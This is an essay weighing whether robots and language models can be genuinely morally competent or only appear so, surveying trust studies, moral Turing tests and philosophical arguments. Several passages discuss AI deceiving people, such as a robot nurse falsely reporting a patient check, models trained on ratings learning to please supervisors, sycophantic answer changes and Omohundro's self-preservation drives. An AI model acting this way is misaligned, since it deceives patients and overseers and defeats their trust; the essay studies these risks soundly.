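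If a robot nurse keeps mishearing room numbers, it should lose performance trust, and the hospital should have it repaired. If it says it checked on a patient when it didn't, it should lose moral trust too, even if the patient was fine. A single question about trust might produce the same low score in both cases, so the hospital wouldn't know what to fix.

A machine's score for moral trust may depend partly on how well it performs. If people infer good motives from intelligence, a robot that reads scans very well may score higher for moral trust even if it has done nothing to show good motives. Users' ratings may therefore be an unreliable guide to a machine's character.

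People don't treat every improvement as a reason for trust, though. In Myers and Everett's last study, participants who expected a larger rise in moral motivation also expected a larger rise in trustworthiness. Among people who expected the same rise in motivation, those who expected a larger rise in moral competence expected a slightly smaller rise in trustworthiness. This resembles the finding that people prefer an immoral person to be incompetent. A machine that understands people's moral reactions without sharing their concerns could be better at getting around those reactions.

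Trust and fear can also increase together. The same participants expected the breakthrough to make both Tom and the AI more trustworthy and more dangerous. On the Trust in Automation Scale, a common questionnaire, expecting harm lowers the trust score, so the two changes could partly cancel out in the total.

### Comparing moral answers without knowing who wrote them

People can also judge a machine by what it says about morality, which seems a better guide to its moral competence than a description of its intelligence. In an ordinary Turing test, a judge tries to tell a computer's answers from a human's. In 2000, Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version of the test, along with a comparative one that a machine passes if the judge finds its answers at least as moral as the human's. Philosophers dispute whether passing would show any moral competence, but the test does show which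 answers people find impressive.

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran both versions with 286 American adults. They used ten scenarios from Aharoni's earlier research on moral and conventional wrongs, such as robbing a man at gunpoint and wearing a t-shirt to a funeral. Students in an introductory philosophy course had explained in a few sentences why each act was or wasn't wrong. Trained raters picked the best student answer for each scenario, and the researchers paired it with the first answer from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. Participants compared the answers without knowing that a machine had written half of them, and only seven guessed that an AI was involved.

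Participants preferred GPT-4's answers to the students' on most measures. On average, GPT-4 won about three more pairs out of ten than the students for intelligence, but only about 1.5 more for trustworthiness and 1.2 more for virtue. Compassion showed no reliable difference. This pattern is what we would expect if people mainly noticed that the answers were intelligent and drew some weaker conclusions about the writer's character.

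The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. They chose correctly between 58 and 82 percent of the time, depending on the scenario. Seventy percent of participants mentioned word choice, and the same share mentioned length. GPT-4's answers were about a quarter longer on average, even though the researchers had told it to be brief.

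Longer and more polished answers may also have affected the earlier ratings. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply published in the same journal, attributes GPT-4's advantage to style. Aharoni and colleagues acknowledge that style may have helped people spot the computer, but point out that style and content are hard to separate because readers rely on word choice to work out what an author means. They are right, but a nurse who writes well about patients' dignity may still neglect patients.

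A more serious limitation is that many of the cases were easy. Almost everyone agrees that armed robbery is wrong, so participants were mostly comparing explanations of a verdict they already accepted. An author could explain that verdict well without knowing what to do when two duties conflict. Aharoni's own research with prison inmates also suggests that recognising such wrongs is a poor test of whether someone cares about them.

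*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) used harder cases and a stronger human competitor, comparing advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with advice by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the model's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. In another study by the same researchers, people also preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary participants, though the differences were small.

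This rules out the explanation that people prefer language models' advice only to that of students in a hurry. But when raters call advice "correct", they mean that they agree with it, and nobody has established the right answers to dilemmas this hard. If the raters were wrong about a dilemma, they would have penalised whichever adviser was right. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cautioned that because the questions sent to the column are so difficult, readers should take studies of AI's ethical ability "with a grain of salt".

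High ratings are also weaker evidence of moral competence for a language model than for a columnist. Companies train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so the models produce more of the kinds of answers people like. A columnist wants to please readers too, but has usually learned about morality by living among other people. The model is more like the robot that a company trained on the ward manager's own checklist.

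### When people know that the adviser is a machine

People often judge moral advice more harshly if they think a machine wrote it. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed 153 people moral judgments and justifications written either by humans or by one of two models from OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 family. Participants guessed who wrote each one, with a small bonus for correct guesses, and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed correctly 64 percent of the time in the experiment with the older model and 71 percent in the one with the newer model.

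In dilemmas that involve harming someone directly, such as pushing a stranger off a footbridge, participants agreed with the newer model's answers more than with the human ones. Overall, though, they agreed less with answers they believed were machine-made, regardless of who had written them. This could be prejudice against machines, or people may guess that a machine wrote an answer because they dislike it. Participants tended to reject cost-benefit arguments, and Garcia and colleagues suggest that participants expected an AI to argue that way. If so, participants were wrong about these models, which were no more utilitarian than the human participants. The newer model was even less utilitarian than the humans in the dilemmas about direct harm.

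Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, avoided this ambiguity by telling participants whether the adviser was a human expert or an AI. In the first of their four studies, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers won't find the people hiding with it. They gave their own opinion, then read an adviser's recommendation. The human and the AI gave the same advice for the same reasons, yet participants trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it in future, and would blame someone more for following its advice.

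Since the advice was identical, its quality can't explain the difference. But the distrust may be reasonable. When participants agreed with a piece of advice, they were less confident that they would agree with the adviser on other problems if the adviser was an AI. They seem to have suspected that the AI had got lucky. We can infer something from one good answer about how a person will handle other cases, because we know roughly how people learn morality. We know much less about how a machine arrived at the same answer. In this respect, the participants were distinguishing moral performance from moral competence, although they had no evidence that this AI lacked competence.

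As in the original footbridge experiments, participants also distrusted advisers who recommended killing someone as a means of saving others, whether the adviser was a human or an AI. When the death was only a side effect, they trusted utilitarian advisers more than non-utilitarian ones. Much of this preference came from agreement with the advice, since most participants favoured the sacrifice in these cases. After Myers and Everett took agreement into account, participants trusted non-utilitarian advisers somewhat more in both kinds of case.

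Agreement was by far the best predictor of trust in an adviser, but it is only as good a guide to moral competence as the judgment of the person being agreed with. The manager knows a lot about confused patients, so she may learn something from a robot that agrees with her about how to treat one. She would learn less from its agreement about the footbridge dilemma.

People's stated trust in machines may not match how they use them. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, participants generally said they trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones. But they tended to move their own judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. A hospital that surveyed its staff and found little trust in AI could therefore wrongly conclude that AI advice wouldn't sway them.

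### A warm or professional manner

A machine's manner could be an especially misleading sign of moral competence, because designers can change it without changing anything else. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao with 447 people in China. Participants first chatted for about six minutes about personal stress with a chatbot that was either warm, using emojis and expressions of care, or formal and efficient. They then read a moral dilemma, and the chatbot gave a scripted recommendation either to accept harm to one person for the sake of others or to refuse to cause harm.

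When nobody's life was at stake, participants tended to find the warm chatbot more caring and trustworthy than the formal one. In life-or-death cases, they attributed more moral agency and emotion to the formal chatbot, particularly if it recommended the sacrifice. Warmth by itself did not make the chatbot seem to have more moral emotion, nor did formality by itself make it seem more capable of moral choice. Participants seem to have judged whether the chatbot's manner suited the situation. That is a sensible way to judge a human, since a nurse who jokes during a cardiac arrest may not understand how serious it is.

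But the researchers had written both manners and both recommendations in advance, so a good match didn't show that the chatbot had understood anything. Zhang stresses that the study measured only what people attribute to chatbots. The study suggests that people look for something more sophisticated than friendliness, and that they can find it in scripted responses.

### After the machine does something wrong

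A robot facing two conflicting norms must break one of them, and what it says afterwards can affect whether people still trust it. It can explain why it acted, or it can justify the action by also saying which norms or values the action upheld. If a patient complains that a robot nurse withheld morphine, the robot might explain that the doctor hadn't approved another dose. To justify the refusal, it could add that another dose might have stopped the patient's breathing and that protecting his life came first.

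*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments on this distinction with 3,596 participants. Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, even among people who disagreed with the robot's choice. The paper concludes that people can blame a robot for what it did while appreciating its general ability to make trustworthy decisions. We do the same with colleagues who we think made the wrong decision for decent reasons.

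We also assume that a colleague's stated reasons are usually at least close to the reasons she acted on. A robot's justification deserves the same credit only if the norm it cites affected its choice. Malle and Scheutz describe a robot that would distinguish its planned actions from accidents, and an engineer could check its account against a record of its plans. A language model, by contrast, can write equally persuasive defences of giving the morphine and of withholding it. This shows that it knows which considerations people find relevant, which is part of moral competence, but not that it acted on them.

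People seem to notice some justifications that can't be true. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch study the bad intentions and hidden risks that people imagine when they get an overly generous offer, such as a cookie that comes with two dollars. In earlier experiments, a robot had explained such an offer by saying that it had eaten cookies with friends. Lebrun and colleagues consider this implausible for a robot, and find that plausible explanations reduce people's suspicions. By judging plausibility, people can reject a robot's claim to have eaten, but they can't detect a false claim that it put the patient's safety first.

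In other experiments, reported in *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots’ (Im)Moral Behaviors*, a robot explained morally ambiguous behaviour by appealing to its own interests, other people's interests, or what was good, logical or normal. Which explanation the robot gave had little effect on trust or moral judgments, whether participants watched it on video or met it in person. Perhaps a justification helps mainly when people already think the robot has done wrong, since ambiguous behaviour may provoke little disapproval for a justification to reduce.

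Some violations are also hard to justify. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* reports that people offered the fewest justifications for robots that hid something about themselves, such as a capability. People were also the most likely to say in these cases that someone other than the robot was involved. This seems right, because a robot nurse that secretly records patients is probably doing what its maker or the hospital wanted.

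Designers sometimes hope that people will forgive a robot more easily if it is lifelike. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2026) describes an experiment in which fifty young men talked and made decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some of the men and stayed still with the others. Sometimes it gave sound advice, and sometimes it interrupted or pressed illogical suggestions.

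The errors reduced trust in the robot and its influence on decisions, whether or not it was expressive. But when an expressive robot made errors, activity rose in two brain regions, one involved in detecting broken expectations and one involved in inferring what others intend. Activity in the two regions also became more closely linked, which predicted a rise in the hormone oxytocin. Men with higher oxytocin levels trusted the robot less and took its advice less often. Ayaz and colleagues conclude that people treat an error as a technical fault when the robot is motionless, but more like a social offence when it is animated.

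This conclusion is tentative because the experiment had only 50 participants, all young men, and used one kind of robot. It also tested rudeness and bad reasoning, not lying or cruelty. Still, it gives designers little reason to expect that gestures will protect a robot's reputation, and *Politeness cannot make up for robots’ errors* reaches a similar conclusion about good manners. These findings are mildly reassuring because they suggest that people respond to a robot's errors even when its manner is pleasant, though they can do so only when the errors are visible.

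People may also hold one machine's behaviour against others. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that an immoral act made people more likely to see the agent as capable of wrongdoing, and that the effect was larger for a chatbot than for a human assistant. In the words of its subtitle, people judge all AIs "for the actions of one". This is sensible for copies of the same system. If one robot nurse lies about a dose, the manager has good reason to doubt every robot on the ward that runs the same software. She would have much less reason to doubt all her human nurses because one of them lied. She also has less reason to doubt a robot from another manufacturer, which may run very different software.

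## Is meeting people's expectations enough for genuine moral competence?

When the ward manager doubts all her robots because one lied, she is judging them by conduct. She judges her nurses by conduct too, since she can't look inside their heads either. Some philosophers conclude that if conduct is enough for judging people, we can't fairly ask for more from a robot.

### The argument from appearances

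The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh made this case around 2010. He points out that people hardly ever investigate whether others are really conscious or free before trusting or blaming them. They presume it, and if they come to doubt it, they look at how the person comes across. Even a court deciding whether a killer was responsible can only reconstruct the crime and try to imagine his state of mind, and nobody can check that reconstruction against his actual mind. Some reconstructions are still better than others, so judging by appearances doesn't make every judgment equally good.

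Coeckelbergh concludes that we would be justified in holding a robot responsible to the extent that it appeared to have the capacities we look for in a moral agent. He calls this "virtual" responsibility and thinks it should lead only to virtual blame and punishment, such as scolding a robot that then looks unhappy. He didn't think any robot of the time came close, and he leaves open whether a robot that did would really be a moral agent. His argument therefore supports a way of treating such a robot, but doesn't establish that it is morally competent.

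The strongest case for that conclusion goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can observe another being's inner states, so we have to judge people's moral competence by what they do and say.
2. We are often justified in judging people competent on this basis.
3. If a pattern of conduct justifies this judgment about one being, it justifies the same judgment about any other being with the same pattern, unless there is a relevant difference between them.
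4. What a being is made of, and how it came to exist, are not relevant differences.
5. A robot could meet folk expectations as consistently as a competent person does.
6. We would therefore be justified in judging such a robot morally competent.
7. There is nothing more to moral competence than the conduct that justifies us in attributing it.

The first six steps support the evidence claim, and the seventh is needed to reach the sufficiency claim. None of the seven steps is relevant to the acceptance claim, which is only a prediction about how people will react.

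### Ethical behaviourism

In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, Danaher defends a similar argument about moral status. A being has moral status if there are ethical limits on how we may treat it. According to Danaher's "ethical behaviourism", a robot that consistently behaves much like a being with moral status should have the same status. Suppose we think it is wrong to kick a dog because it yelps and flinches. If a robot yelps and flinches in the same circumstances, we must either protect it too or reconsider whether yelping and flinching are good grounds for protecting the dog. Danaher thinks any better grounds would also be observable, so a robot could match them.

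He claims only that behaviour is sufficient evidence of whatever moral status depends on, and accepts that this may be sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a human but experiences nothing. He argues that we should treat it as we would treat any human, because we could never find out that it was a zombie.

Danaher therefore offers no support for the seventh step, which is the weakest. The manager could be justified in trusting a nurse and still be wrong about him, if he hid his faults well enough. That would be impossible if competence were nothing more than the conduct that justifies us in attributing it. A defender could say that competence is how someone would behave in every possible situation, including those nobody has seen. That is more plausible, but it doesn't support the sufficiency claim, because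 people decide whether someone meets their expectations after seeing only a few situations.

The evidence claim is harder to assess, partly because mistakes about competence have different consequences from mistakes about moral status. Danaher cites philosophers who think we should include a being in our moral concern if we are unsure about its status, since it is worse to mistreat a being that matters than to be kind to one that doesn't. When we are unsure about a being's competence, it is usually safer to doubt it. If the manager doubts a competent robot, she has to find someone else for the night shift, but if she trusts an incompetent one, a patient may die. Evidence strong enough to justify treating a robot kindly may therefore be much too weak to justify trusting it with patients' medication.

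In another respect, competence is easier to infer than sentience. A robot's scream is weak evidence that it feels pain, because a loudspeaker can produce the sound. Good responses to a long series of unfamiliar moral problems are much harder to produce, because whatever produces them has to detect the features that make a response right, or other features that reliably accompany them. So an argument from behaviour could have some force for competence even if it fails for pain.

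### What the maker was trying to build

Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, argues that we infer what is going on inside a being by looking for the best explanation of its behaviour, not from the behaviour alone. If a dog yelps when someone hits it, the best explanation is that it feels pain, but if a robot dog does the same, a better explanation is that its makers designed it to simulate pain. Real pain would complicate the design without improving the robot's outward performance, and nobody currently knows how to build it in. We also know that real dogs have nervous systems like ours and share our evolutionary ancestry, whereas robot dogs do not.

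Danaher had considered a version of this objection, which Michael Hauskeller raised about robot lovers. Danaher replied that humans also design animals by breeding them and may soon design children through genetic engineering, but a designed child would have the same moral status as any other. He is right about the child, but Smids argues that a sign of a mind is weaker evidence if we know that someone built the being to display it, not that designed beings can't have minds. The fourth step of the argument is therefore wrong if it means that a robot's origin is irrelevant as evidence.

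How much it matters for competence that a robot was trained to meet people's expectations depends on what it learned from that training. Suppose a robot nurse withholds morphine and says that another dose could stop the patient's breathing. One explanation is that it took the danger into account, and another is that its maker trained it to do what supervisors approve of. Both could be true. A robot that has to satisfy good supervisors in many different situations might learn to protect patients because no other strategy works as well. Human nurses also learn partly from their teachers' approval. The case is different when a robot acts as if it is in pain, because training could teach it to simulate pain without feeling any.

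The robot's training makes its good conduct weaker evidence of moral competence, but still some evidence. How much weaker depends mainly on whether the robot had an easier way to win approval, such as learning which phrases supervisors like. If it did, the manager has little reason to think that it learned to protect patients instead.

### Moral zombies

A robot could pass every test of conduct and still lack something that moral competence requires. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) imagines beings that act as we do in moral matters but feel nothing. A moral zombie gives to charity and defends the vulnerable, but it feels no pleasure when it saves a life and no guilt when it kills. Véliz argues that it couldn't be a moral agent, because nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without knowing what pain feels like. A machine without feelings could have "values" only as items on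 a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight.

In one of Véliz's examples, a robot sees someone struggling with heavy groceries and offers to carry them. She argues that the person's sore arms aren't a reason for the robot to help, because it can't want to relieve them and doesn't know what soreness is like. In her view, the robot is only following an instruction. She doesn't require people to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour because they know what pain is like in general.

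Functionalists reply that anything that acts like a moral agent is one. Véliz's first answer is that machines may never fully match human moral conduct, because a set of instructions is only a proxy for moral reasons. A programmer might tell a robot not to make people cry, as a proxy for not making them suffer. This rule would work fairly well, but it would wrongly stop the robot from vaccinating a child who would cry. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but the robot would still go wrong in cases nobody had foreseen.

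This is a prediction that such robots will eventually behave badly. If they do, they will also fail to meet people's expectations, so the prediction gives us no reason to doubt a robot that continues to meet them. It is also more convincing for systems with hand-written rules than for systems that learn from many examples, although the latter can learn bad proxies too.

Her second answer, which she considers more important, is that treating algorithms as moral agents would let the people who build and run them escape responsibility. This is a good reason to be careful about whom we blame, but it isn't evidence about what a machine understands. A hospital could also recognise its robot as morally competent and still pay for the harm it caused, as it does when its nurses cause harm.

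The objection therefore depends on whether moral understanding requires feeling, and Semler argues that it does not. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, and she thinks the same is true of wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard. She says having a concept means being able to use it accurately and appropriately. For moral concepts, this probably includes distinguishing moral norms from conventional ones. Concepts such as equality and democracy don't seem to require any particular feeling.

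Pain is a harder case because its moral importance seems to come from how it feels. Suppose a patient hides his pain because he doesn't want to be a nuisance. A robot that relies on groans to detect pain will neglect him, but a better robot might notice that he has stopped eating and tenses when someone moves him. If that robot handled every such case as well as the best nurses do, it would be hard to name a mistake caused by its never having felt pain.

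Véliz could still say that the robot was responding to signs of pain and not to the pain itself. A nurse also learns about the patient's pain through signs, but she knows from experience what they are signs of. A robot without feelings can't be genuinely competent if competence requires this knowledge, but it might be if competence requires only responding correctly to the facts about patients that make an act right or wrong. I find the second view more plausible for judging whether a refusal of morphine was competent, but less plausible for judging whether the refusal showed compassion.

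The two views also affect the evidence claim differently. If Véliz is right, a robot's conduct is good evidence of moral competence only if it is also good evidence of sentience, and Smids's robot dog suggests that it isn't. If Semler is right, the evidence claim avoids this problem, but the sufficiency claim still doesn't follow. She thinks moral agents must understand and respond to moral reasons, which a nurse who had only memorised ten thousand cases would not do.

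### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser objected to autonomous weapons because they thought that acting rightly requires acting for the right reasons, and that machines could not do this. Véliz draws on a similar idea from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who holds that people deserve praise for doing the right thing only if they do it for the reasons that make it right. On this view, a nurse who protects his patients only to stay out of trouble doesn't deserve praise for it.

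Genuine moral competence, by definition, also requires acting for the right reasons. Meeting people's expectations is therefore not enough if someone can do it without acting for those reasons, and the nurse who wants to stay out of trouble can do it for weeks. A defender might reply that people expect each other to act for good reasons, so this nurse doesn't meet their expectations. That would save the claim that meeting expectations is enough, but the manager could then not tell whether her nurses meet her expectations.

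The further claim that machines can't act for reasons is less secure. Semler includes Purves and his colleagues among those who tie moral judgment to conscious experience. In reply, she points out that the main theories treat belief as an internal representation, a pattern of behaviour, or a state with certain causes and effects, none of which has to involve feeling. If a robot represents the danger to a patient's breathing and withholds morphine because of it, that danger is arguably its reason.

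An examiner can partly test this by changing the facts. If the doctor approves another dose and the danger has passed, the robot should give the morphine. If the danger remains but nobody would find out about an overdose, it should still refuse. A robot that refuses whenever it hears the word "morphine" will fail the first test, and one guided only by its supervisor's approval may fail the second. We learn more from such tests than from the robot's own explanation. The objection defeats the claim that meeting expectations is enough for moral competence, but it helps show which conduct would count as evidence of that competence.

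Véliz also argues that people can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only reprogram it. Her examples include algorithms that find poor and vulnerable people who might pay for expensive, low-quality colleges. Those programs can't wonder whether they should be doing this. Language models are different because they often change their answers when a user points out something relevant. However, they also sometimes change a correct answer merely because the user insists, so a changed answer doesn't show that the model recognised a good reason.

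### Responsibility without free will

R. Jay Wallace argued in 1994 that a person is morally responsible only if they can grasp moral reasons and govern their conduct by them. Véliz similarly holds that moral agents must recognise other people's claims and answer to them. A robot nurse can apologise for a late dose, but on these views it isn't taking responsibility if it can't grasp why the delay matters to the patient.

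Malle sets metaphysical free will aside and asks only whether the robot can take criticism into account in its next choice, which roughly fits how people assign blame. But Wallace doesn't require metaphysical free will either, and Véliz deliberately leaves it out of her account. They both require a grasp of moral reasons, and a machine could learn from criticism without that. For example, a spam filter improves when users correct it, even though it doesn't understand why they object to spam.

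Véliz weakens her case by saying that we don't feel outrage at algorithms because they couldn't have acted otherwise, given their design and input. A sceptic about free will could say the same of people. Her claim that we don't feel outrage is also doubtful, since some students accused the robot Robovie of lying or cheating. Her other explanation, that algorithms have neither good nor ill will, is better because it doesn't depend on free will.

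Philosophers may also have set some requirements for responsibility with only humans in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), accounts of responsibility usually describe human agents whose actions have well-defined, direct consequences. A hospital robot's mistake might involve a programmer, a manager and a nurse who ignored a warning. It would be hard to say how responsible each person was, even if everyone agreed about what the robot understood.

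Someone can also be competent without being responsible. A trainee doctor, for example, may make an excellent judgment for which her supervisor is answerable. So proving that a robot can't be responsible wouldn't prove that it lacks moral competence, unless the reason was that it couldn't grasp moral considerations. That reason would count against the sufficiency claim, because a robot might convince people without this grasp. It wouldn't affect the acceptance claim, since people can blame a robot that doesn't deserve it.

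Treating responsibility as virtual doesn't solve the problem. Véliz says that punishing robots would be "mere staging", because a being that values nothing has nothing to lose. Coeckelbergh himself doubts that virtual punishment would do society much good. The family of a patient who received an overdose would want to know who allowed it, and they wouldn't learn that from a robot's display of sadness.

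### Following norms without caring

Coeckelbergh also worries that robots that merely follow rules would resemble psychopaths and be dangerous. He suggests that future robots might learn to appear to have emotions. This might help people accept them but would do little to make them safe, because a charming psychopath also appears to have emotions.

Véliz uses psychopaths to argue that intelligence isn't enough for moral agency. She thinks moral agency also requires sentience, and replies to the objection that psychopaths feel pleasure and pain by saying that sentience is necessary but not sufficient. Moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, she adds, may be necessary too. She also cites evidence that psychopaths with a higher tolerance for pain tend to be more callous, which fits her view but doesn't show that feeling pain makes people care.

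Malle replies that an agent may show that it cares through what it attends to and prioritises. A robot might keep checking on a frightened patient, notice when he gets worse and put him ahead of its other tasks, which is much of what we want from a caring nurse. The comparison with psychopaths is also imperfect. Psychopaths are dangerous partly because of what they want for themselves, such as money or status, and a robot might have no interest in either.

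But a robot doesn't need feelings to have goals that conflict with a patient's interests. Véliz discusses Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AI systems will develop "drives" to protect themselves and acquire resources, because doing so helps them achieve their goals. She objects that the word "drives" is misleading, since the systems don't feel any pull towards these things. She may be right about the word, but if a robot neglects a patient to finish its rounds on time, the patient suffers whether or not the robot felt an urge to finish.

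Whether Malle's answer works depends on what counts as attention. An engineer can make a robot turn its head towards whoever is speaking, so this behaviour is almost no evidence of the robot's priorities. Seeing the robot fall behind on its rounds because a patient needed help would be better evidence, and knowing how it ranks its rounds against a patient's needs when it decides would be better still. Malle's answer therefore supports the evidence claim only if we look at the priorities that determine the robot's decisions, which a patient usually can't see.

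### Imitation and verification

If outward signs can mislead us this easily, a test based on imitation will have the same problem. In the moral Turing test, judges compare a machine's moral answers with a human's. Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue in *Against the moral Turing test* that such tests are vulnerable to deception and can pass systems that reason badly. They add that a system may pass while performing worse morally than it could. For example, a machine that could identify the flaw in a common excuse for neglecting elderly patients might have to pretend to accept it to seem human.

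Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that the test measures conversation, while morality is mainly about action. This criticism of the test is fair, but it applies less to ordinary people's expectations, which include acting well. It would apply to a manager who interviewed a robot about patient care but never watched it work.

*The Moral Turing Test* (2024) defends the test as a good sufficiency test for whether an AI can act morally, meaning that passing shows that it can, but failing doesn't show that it can't. This addresses the worry that a good machine might fail because it doesn't seem human. It doesn't address deception, since a successful deceiver passes. An agent can also act morally on many occasions without genuine moral competence.

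Arnold and Scheutz prefer verification. They want engineers to design systems with transparent decision-making that explicitly represents the norms it uses, so that people can check whether it will reliably lead to good conduct. For example, an inspector might find that a robot nurse has a norm requiring a doctor's approval for morphine and a more important norm protecting the patient's life. The inspector could then trace a refusal to give morphine to these norms and predict what the robot would do if the doctor approved the dose.

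Scheutz, who made this proposal, also developed the expectations framework with Malle. The proposal and the framework are compatible, since engineers can use the framework to guide what they try to build and verification to check whether they succeeded. But Scheutz considers behaving like a moral human an inadequate test of a machine. His objection counts against the sufficiency claim, and against the evidence claim when the only evidence is imitation.

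Danaher could accept verification, because he counts brain activity as observable behaviour and could presumably say the same of a robot's processing. But patients and ward managers don't inspect a robot's processing when they decide whether it meets their expectations. If the decisive evidence is in the processing, meeting those expectations is not what justifies us in judging the robot competent.

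Verification is also limited because it can show that a robot follows certain norms, but not that they are the right ones. For example, an inspector could verify that a military robot always follows a norm of keeping quiet about its unit's crimes. The method also works best when engineers have written the norms into the system explicitly. A company may publish the norms it wants its language model to follow, but the model's answers come from what it learned in training, and an inspector can't simply identify the norms by examining its internal workings.

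Some critics would reject even a successful verification. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that attempts to build ethics into machines rest on a flawed understanding of ethics. Véliz could say that the inspector had verified only a list of proxies. A hospital might reasonably care less about this objection if the list worked well on its wards, but it would then be relying on the robot's moral performance in familiar cases rather than on the robot's moral competence.

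### When the usual background is missing

The third step of the argument, that the same conduct justifies the same judgment, has an exception for relevant differences, and background knowledge can be such a difference. Suppose two pupils hand in identical, perfect exams, and the teacher learns that one had seen the answers beforehand. She can fairly draw different conclusions about what they know. Danaher says that we must either treat similar behaviour alike or reconsider our use of it as evidence. But the teacher can still trust exams in general while doubting the result of a pupil who saw the answers.

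Smids grants that behaviour is enough to establish the moral status of humans. People's good conduct is also often good evidence of their moral competence, but this depends on facts such as their similar upbringings and the difficulty of keeping up a pretence for years. We can't assume these facts hold for robots, because a robot hasn't grown up among people and doesn't give up a break when it sits with a lonely patient.

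Not all of this background is necessary, though. Danaher asks us to imagine someone who learns that their loving spouse of twenty years is an alien with a silicon-based body. He thinks it would be cruel to deny the spouse moral status, and most people would probably still believe that the spouse was a decent person. The alien doesn't share our biology, but twenty years of marriage include many illnesses and temptations that nobody could have rehearsed for. If a company had built the spouse to keep a customer happy, cruelty to the spouse might still be wrong, but there would be much more reason to wonder what the twenty years of kindness had shown about the spouse's character.

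So we can't automatically infer competence from good conduct in robots as we do in people, but other evidence could replace some of the missing background. Suppose the manager gives a robot problems that its makers couldn't have prepared it for, and that a competent robot would satisfy her nine times in ten and an incompetent one three times in ten. If she starts with even odds and the robot satisfies her, the probability that it is competent rises to 75 percent. That is lower than the 90 percent she could reach with a nurse in the earlier example, but much better than the 50 percent she had when the company had trained the robot on her own checklist. She could raise it further with more such problems, if they varied enough that no single shortcut would solve them all.

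## Can tests of language models get behind the outward signs?

A ward manager who wants to test a language model on unfamiliar moral problems will struggle to find any. The model was trained on a large part of what people have written, including codes of nursing conduct, advice columns, and the standard philosophical dilemmas and decades of commentary on them. UAB Reporter describes today's models as having essentially memorised the internet, so they can give the answers to the moral test questions that experts wrote for people.

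Until recently, people who could explain why a colleague deserved blame, or apologise in a way that fitted what had gone wrong, had almost always learned to do so by living among others who criticised, excused and forgave them. A language model can learn the words, the usual norms and the structure of a good justification from text alone, so these outward signs may be weaker evidence of moral competence in a model than in a person.

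Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, point out that companies train most models to predict a probable next token, which is a word or part of one. That objective doesn't require a model to weigh the values at stake, but a model might still do so, because one way to predict what a careful nurse would write is to keep track of what matters to her. Some models, though, have clearly relied on something cruder. *Discerning What Matters* cites work from 2022 in which language models beat people on collections of ethics questions while making basic mistakes that people rarely make. The researchers could reverse the models' verdicts by rewording a case without changing any morally important detail.

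### The facsimile problem

In February 2026, Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. They argue that current tests measure moral performance and can't establish moral competence. They call one obstacle the facsimile problem. As Libert and colleagues explain it, a model may imitate the surface form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. A good enough imitation will get every familiar question right, so an examiner learns little by asking more of them.

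Haas and colleagues therefore want adversarial tests, with questions that models are unlikely to have seen and that don't reward guessing what the examiner wants to hear. One example is an unusual case of artificial insemination that leaves a family with tangled relationships. A model that only matched patterns might wrongly treat the case as incest.

They also want examiners to ask the same question in different ways, because models can be brittle. In one case they describe, models gave different, even opposite, answers to identical questions depending on whether the models had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

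The most useful part of the proposal concerns what should change an answer. A competent judge responds to the many considerations that can bear on a moral question and ignores the rest. UAB Reporter gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which is usually wrong but usually fine if the lie protects a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. An examiner could test a model by asking whether a man wrongs his wife if he tells her he is working late on a Monday when he is really meeting her friends. In a second version, he and the friends are planning her birthday party. In a third, the meeting is on a Tuesday instead.

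Only the party should change the answer. A model that condemns the man in all three versions may be reacting to the lie alone, and one whose answer changes with the day is responding to an irrelevant detail. A model that gets all three right has done better, but surprise parties are such a familiar exception that it could have learned this one from text. So the examiner might add that the wife has told her husband that surprises frighten her, which should weaken the party as an excuse. Haas and colleagues want examiners to vary many such details in each question, some relevant and some not. Ten details with two settings each would give 1,024 versions of one story, far more than anyone has written about.

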